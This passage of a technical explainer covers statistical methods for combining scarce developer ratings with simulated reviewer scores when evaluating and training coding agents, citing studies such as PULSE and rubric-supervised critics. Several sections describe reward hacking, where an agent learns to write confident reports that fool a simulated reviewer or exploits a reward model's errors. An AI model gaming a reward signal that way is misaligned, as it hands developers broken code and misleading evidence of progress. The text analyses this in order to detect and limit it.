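|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' ratings alone | 64% | ±6.7 points | – |
| Corrected lenient simulator | 65% | ±5.0 points | ±4.9 points |
| Corrected erratic simulator | 65% | ±8.0 points | ±6.6 points |

The two simulators have the same average bias, but the erratic one makes the estimate worse than if the team had ignored it. The last column shows a remedy from *PPI++* (2023), which gives the simulated scores a weight $\lambda$:

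$$\hat\mu_\lambda=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i+\lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(X_j)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(X_i)\right)$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ gives the plain correction, and $\lambda=0$ gives the developers' average. The best value depends on the data, and here it is about 0.8 for the lenient simulator and 0.2 for the erratic one.

With the best weight and plenty of simulated scores, the variance falls to $(1-\rho^2)$ times that of the human ratings alone, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and human scores on individual sessions. As *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) points out, the simulator therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by a fraction $\rho^2$. The reduction is 47% for the lenient simulator and 3% for the erratic one. In the paper's tests on chat answers, it was at most 12.2% with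 an off-the-shelf judge and 24.8% with one fine-tuned on earlier human choices. These reductions are modest, but a team can predict them from a small pilot.

With very few ratings, the team can't estimate the best weight reliably. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that, for normally distributed scores, the weighted estimate beats the human average only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. The threshold is 0.07 with 200 ratings and 0.28 with 15, so the erratic simulator, whose correlation is 0.18, would probably make the estimate worse in the smaller sample. The evaluation tool in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) does not report corrected figures when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

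### PULSE and the ratings of 15,000 users' sessions

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) applied the weighted estimate to OpenHands, an open-source coding agent in daily use. People used it through a website, which asked them for a rating of one to five stars whenever the agent finished a piece of work. The data cover more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users, who rated only about 5% of the sessions.

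The method, called PULSE, fills the gaps with a model that predicts satisfaction from 15 features of a session. These features include the user's mood and number of messages, the type of task, apparent failures such as insufficient testing, and whether the agent pushed code to the project's repository. The best version, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), had a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings. Three language models that read whole sessions had correlations between 0.14 and 0.23, and their ratings were lower than the users'. In the customer-service study described earlier, a model's judgments were more favorable than people's, so a team can't assume in advance whether simulated ratings will be too high or too low.

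Chen and colleagues randomly assigned conversations to different versions of the agent. The correction narrowed the 95% intervals for the differences between versions by 39.5% on average. When they compared Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its successor, Sonnet 4, the interval based on ratings alone ran from 4.0% worse to 11.8% better for the newer model. The corrected interval ran from 2.0% to 8.1% better.

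The random forest narrowed the intervals by up to 65%, which is more than the method should deliver. Its correlation of 0.29 implies intervals only about 4% narrower, and a 65% reduction would require a correlation above 0.9. A simpler model with a correlation of 0.24 narrowed them by 3 to 6%, about what the theory predicts. One possible explanation is that the forest had trained on the same rated sessions that the correction used. A forest can nearly memorise its training data, so its errors on those sessions would look far smaller than its errors elsewhere. The paper reports accuracy on sessions that the forest had not seen, but doesn't say whether the predictions used in the correction were also for unseen sessions. Until that is clear, 3 to 6% is the safer estimate of what PULSE gains.

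The users who gave ratings also sent noticeably more messages than those who didn't, although the two groups' other features were similar. If users who send more messages are easier or harder to please, the correction will be biased when applied to everyone.

The human ratings are informative even without the correction. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding-related benchmarks, but users rated Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven matching kinds of task. The largest disagreement was on writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19.0 points higher on the benchmark but users rated it 17.9% lower. Some of these comparisons used as few as 35 ratings, and both models are now old. For the two Claude models, benchmark scores and user ratings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.66 across the seven kinds of task.

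PULSE also shows how hard it is to interpret users' behaviour without ratings. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session with GPT-5 and 19.2 with Sonnet 4, and Chen and colleagues interpret the lower number as a sign that users gave up. But users also sent fewer messages, 13.2, when the agent showed them its plan, and they rated that version slightly higher. That drop could be due to chance, but a reward for longer conversations could easily favour the wrong agent.

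### Learning a reward from sparse outcomes

Most sessions have no rating or known outcome, but they still contain evidence about the agent's work. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a reward model on sessions with and without this feedback, again using data from OpenHands. They divided about 38,000 conversations into 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. For just 4% of the segments, they could trace the agent's code to the final merged change and measure how much of it survived.

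OpenAI's o3 model filled in a checklist of 24 features, called Critic Rubrics, for every segment. It had no information about whether the code survived. Thirteen of the features describe faults in the agent's work, such as misunderstanding the request or skipping tests. Nine describe the user's next message, including its mood and any correction or request to undo the work. The other two record technical failures.

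A smaller model with 4 billion parameters, the critic, then learned to predict both the checklist and the outcome. Leaving aside how the two parts are weighted, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \Big(\ell_{\text{features}}(i)+m_i\,\ell_{\text{success}}(i)\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is 1 if the outcome of segment $i$ is known and 0 otherwise. In the most successful version, a segment counts as a success only if all its code survived. In the Save-button session, the critic could learn from the developer's objection to the early commit even if nobody knew what happened to the code.

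Critics needed real outcomes to learn to predict survival. A critic trained only on benchmark tasks did slightly worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.45. AUC is the probability that the critic scores a random success above a random failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The best critic trained on real sessions reached 0.69, which is useful but means it still scores the failure higher in almost a third of such pairs.

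Wang and colleagues also had critics choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task. On the 148 tasks with both successful and failed attempts, a random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time, compared with 63.6% for a critic trained on outcomes alone and 73.8% for the best critic with the checklist. Across all the tasks, including those where the choice couldn't matter, the checklist critic improved on a random choice by only 4.6 points. The method is also sensitive to details, since a critic with the same checklist chose worse than chance, at 45.6%, when it had to predict the exact fraction of surviving code.

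The gain in training was smaller still. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on equally large sets of real segments, chosen in three ways:

| Training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| Random segments | 46.2% |
| Segments that the critic scored highest | 47.8% |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 50.4% |

The model trained on sessions selected by the critic solved only six more tasks out of 500 than the untrained model, which could be chance. Selecting sessions by their known outcomes raised the gain to 19 tasks. Both models were trained to imitate the selected sessions, so the experiment didn't test the critic against an agent that learns to exploit it during reinforcement learning.

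A checklist can also reward conduct that has little to do with what developers keep. Insufficient testing was associated with a success rate 21 points lower on SWE-bench but only 1 point lower in real use. The real success rate was also almost unchanged even when the user replied with frustration, but it was 13 points lower when the user asked to remove or revert something. Frustration may still matter to the team, since users can dislike a session and keep the code.

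### Why a corrected average leaves the reward unrepaired

Subtracting 15 points from every simulated score corrects the average but doesn't change what the agent learns, because a constant added to every reward cancels out in GRPO. The correction affects learning only if it differs between attempts.

A simulated reviewer can also make errors that the agent learns to exploit, even when its average rating looks correct. In the earlier example, it wrongly approved one broken repair in 64, the one with a confident report. That error raises its average by only 1.6 points, well within the margin of error of 200 ratings, yet that repair dominates the training update. A random sample of 200 attempts would contain about three like it, hardly enough to recognise a pattern.

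The team could estimate the simulator's error separately for categories such as confident reports and long changes, but 200 ratings split across 20 categories leave only ten for each. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correction for each category is uncertain by about 0.19 either way, almost as much as the gap between a repair that scores 0.90 and one that scores 0.70.

Another approach is to correct the update instead of the score. An update follows a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's numbers, and this gradient is an average over attempts. Researchers can therefore estimate it from simulated feedback on many attempts, then correct the estimate using the attempts with human feedback. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fully unbiased correction normally keeps a variance proportional to $1/n$, no matter how much simulated feedback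 researchers add.

Their method accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It applies a fraction $a$ of the human correction and leaves $1-a$ of the simulator's bias in place. With abundant simulated feedback, the best fraction is

$$a^*=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias in the gradient and $S$ is the variance in the human gradient that the simulated one can't predict. If $B^2$ and $S/n$ are equal, the method applies half of the correction. With four times as many ratings, it applies 80%. It outperformed earlier ways of mixing the two kinds of feedback on chat preferences and mathematics, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Code was not among the tests, and no such formula can correct a fault that the human-rated attempts don't contain.

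### Ratings go stale

The 15-point correction was measured on the version of the agent that developers rated. Suppose that, after more training, the agent learns to write confident reports and its simulated approval rises from 80% to 90%. Subtracting the same 15 points suggests that real approval rose from 65% to 75%, but developers asked now might approve only 60%.

More ratings of the old agent wouldn't solve this. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model fitted to the first agent's outputs is the best fit only for those outputs. As training moves the agent's outputs away from those, the reward model can mislead the agent, even if the original data were unlimited. Meta's merge judge also did not transfer between versions of the agent.

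One response is to reweight the old ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small set of human preferences to correct a large set of simulated ones. If the human-rated answers came from a different model than the answers in the simulated set, it gives more weight to those that the simulated set's model would be more likely to write. This is harder for coding agents because small differences in probability multiply over a long session. If the new agent is 1% more likely than the old one to write each of 1,000 tokens, the session gets a weight of about 21,000, and a few such sessions would outweigh all the others.

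Another response is to update the reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the current policy's answers during training, which sped up learning in its experiments. But only new ratings can reveal that developers dislike something the old agent never did. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes collecting new labels after a number of training rounds as the usual solution, and warns that over-optimisation is hard to detect without labels for the policy's current kind of output.

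### Dividing the work

The procedure below is an inference from this evidence. None of these works tested it as a whole, and its numbers are rough guides.

Developers' time is best spent on questions that nobody else can answer, and on checking the answers that simulated reviewers give in bulk.

| Decision | Who should make it |
|---|---|
| Does the code do what the request states? | Tests, and a judge that runs the program |
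| What is the answer to the agent's question? | A simulated developer if the specification contains it, otherwise a real one |
| Which of many attempts is better? | A simulated reviewer, with developers rating a sample |
| Is the change worth keeping in this project? | Developers who maintain it |
| Is the newly trained agent better than the last one? | Developers who try both |

A team could then proceed as follows:

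1. Run a pilot. Developers rate about 200 randomly chosen sessions, and the team calculates how closely the simulated scores follow them. A correlation of 0.2 would save only 4% of the ratings, so the team should improve the simulator before relying on it.
2. Separate the ratings by purpose. Some can help to improve the simulator, for instance through fine-tuning. Others serve only to check it, and the simulator must never train on them, or its errors will look too small. The team also reserves some tasks and developers for a final test.
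3. Train in short rounds and collect new ratings after each one. Most should come from a random sample of the current agent's work, including sessions that users abandoned. A company with live users can draw on their reactions as well, as Cursor does.
4. Look for exploits separately. Developers also review some of the highest-scoring attempts and some on which several simulators disagree. These can't simply go into the average. If the team reviews one in ten top-scoring attempts and one in a hundred of the rest, each of the rest must count ten times as much.
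5. Compare the corrected approval rate with the simulated one, and decide whether to continue.

The strongest reason to stop training is that simulated approval rises for two rounds while the corrected rate stays level or falls. The team should also stop if developers increasingly reject the top-scoring attempts, even if the average still looks good. It can then repair the simulator or go back to the last version of the agent that developers preferred.

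Small samples make this decision difficult. At an approval rate of about 64%, comparing two versions with 200 ratings each has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the team could easily miss a five-point decline. Reducing the margin to five points would take around 700 ratings per version, or about 370 with a simulator as consistent as the lenient one. At 20 minutes a rating, those ratings would take developers about 230 or 120 hours per version, respectively. The team can reduce this time further by having developers compare both versions on the same task. Wang and colleagues, in their position paper on the people missing from coding-agent research, recommend visual previews and interactive summaries, which should make each judgement quicker.

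If the team picks the highest-rated of ten versions, some of its lead will be luck. The final test therefore needs new ratings on the reserved tasks, from developers who haven't seen the agent before and don't know which version they are using.
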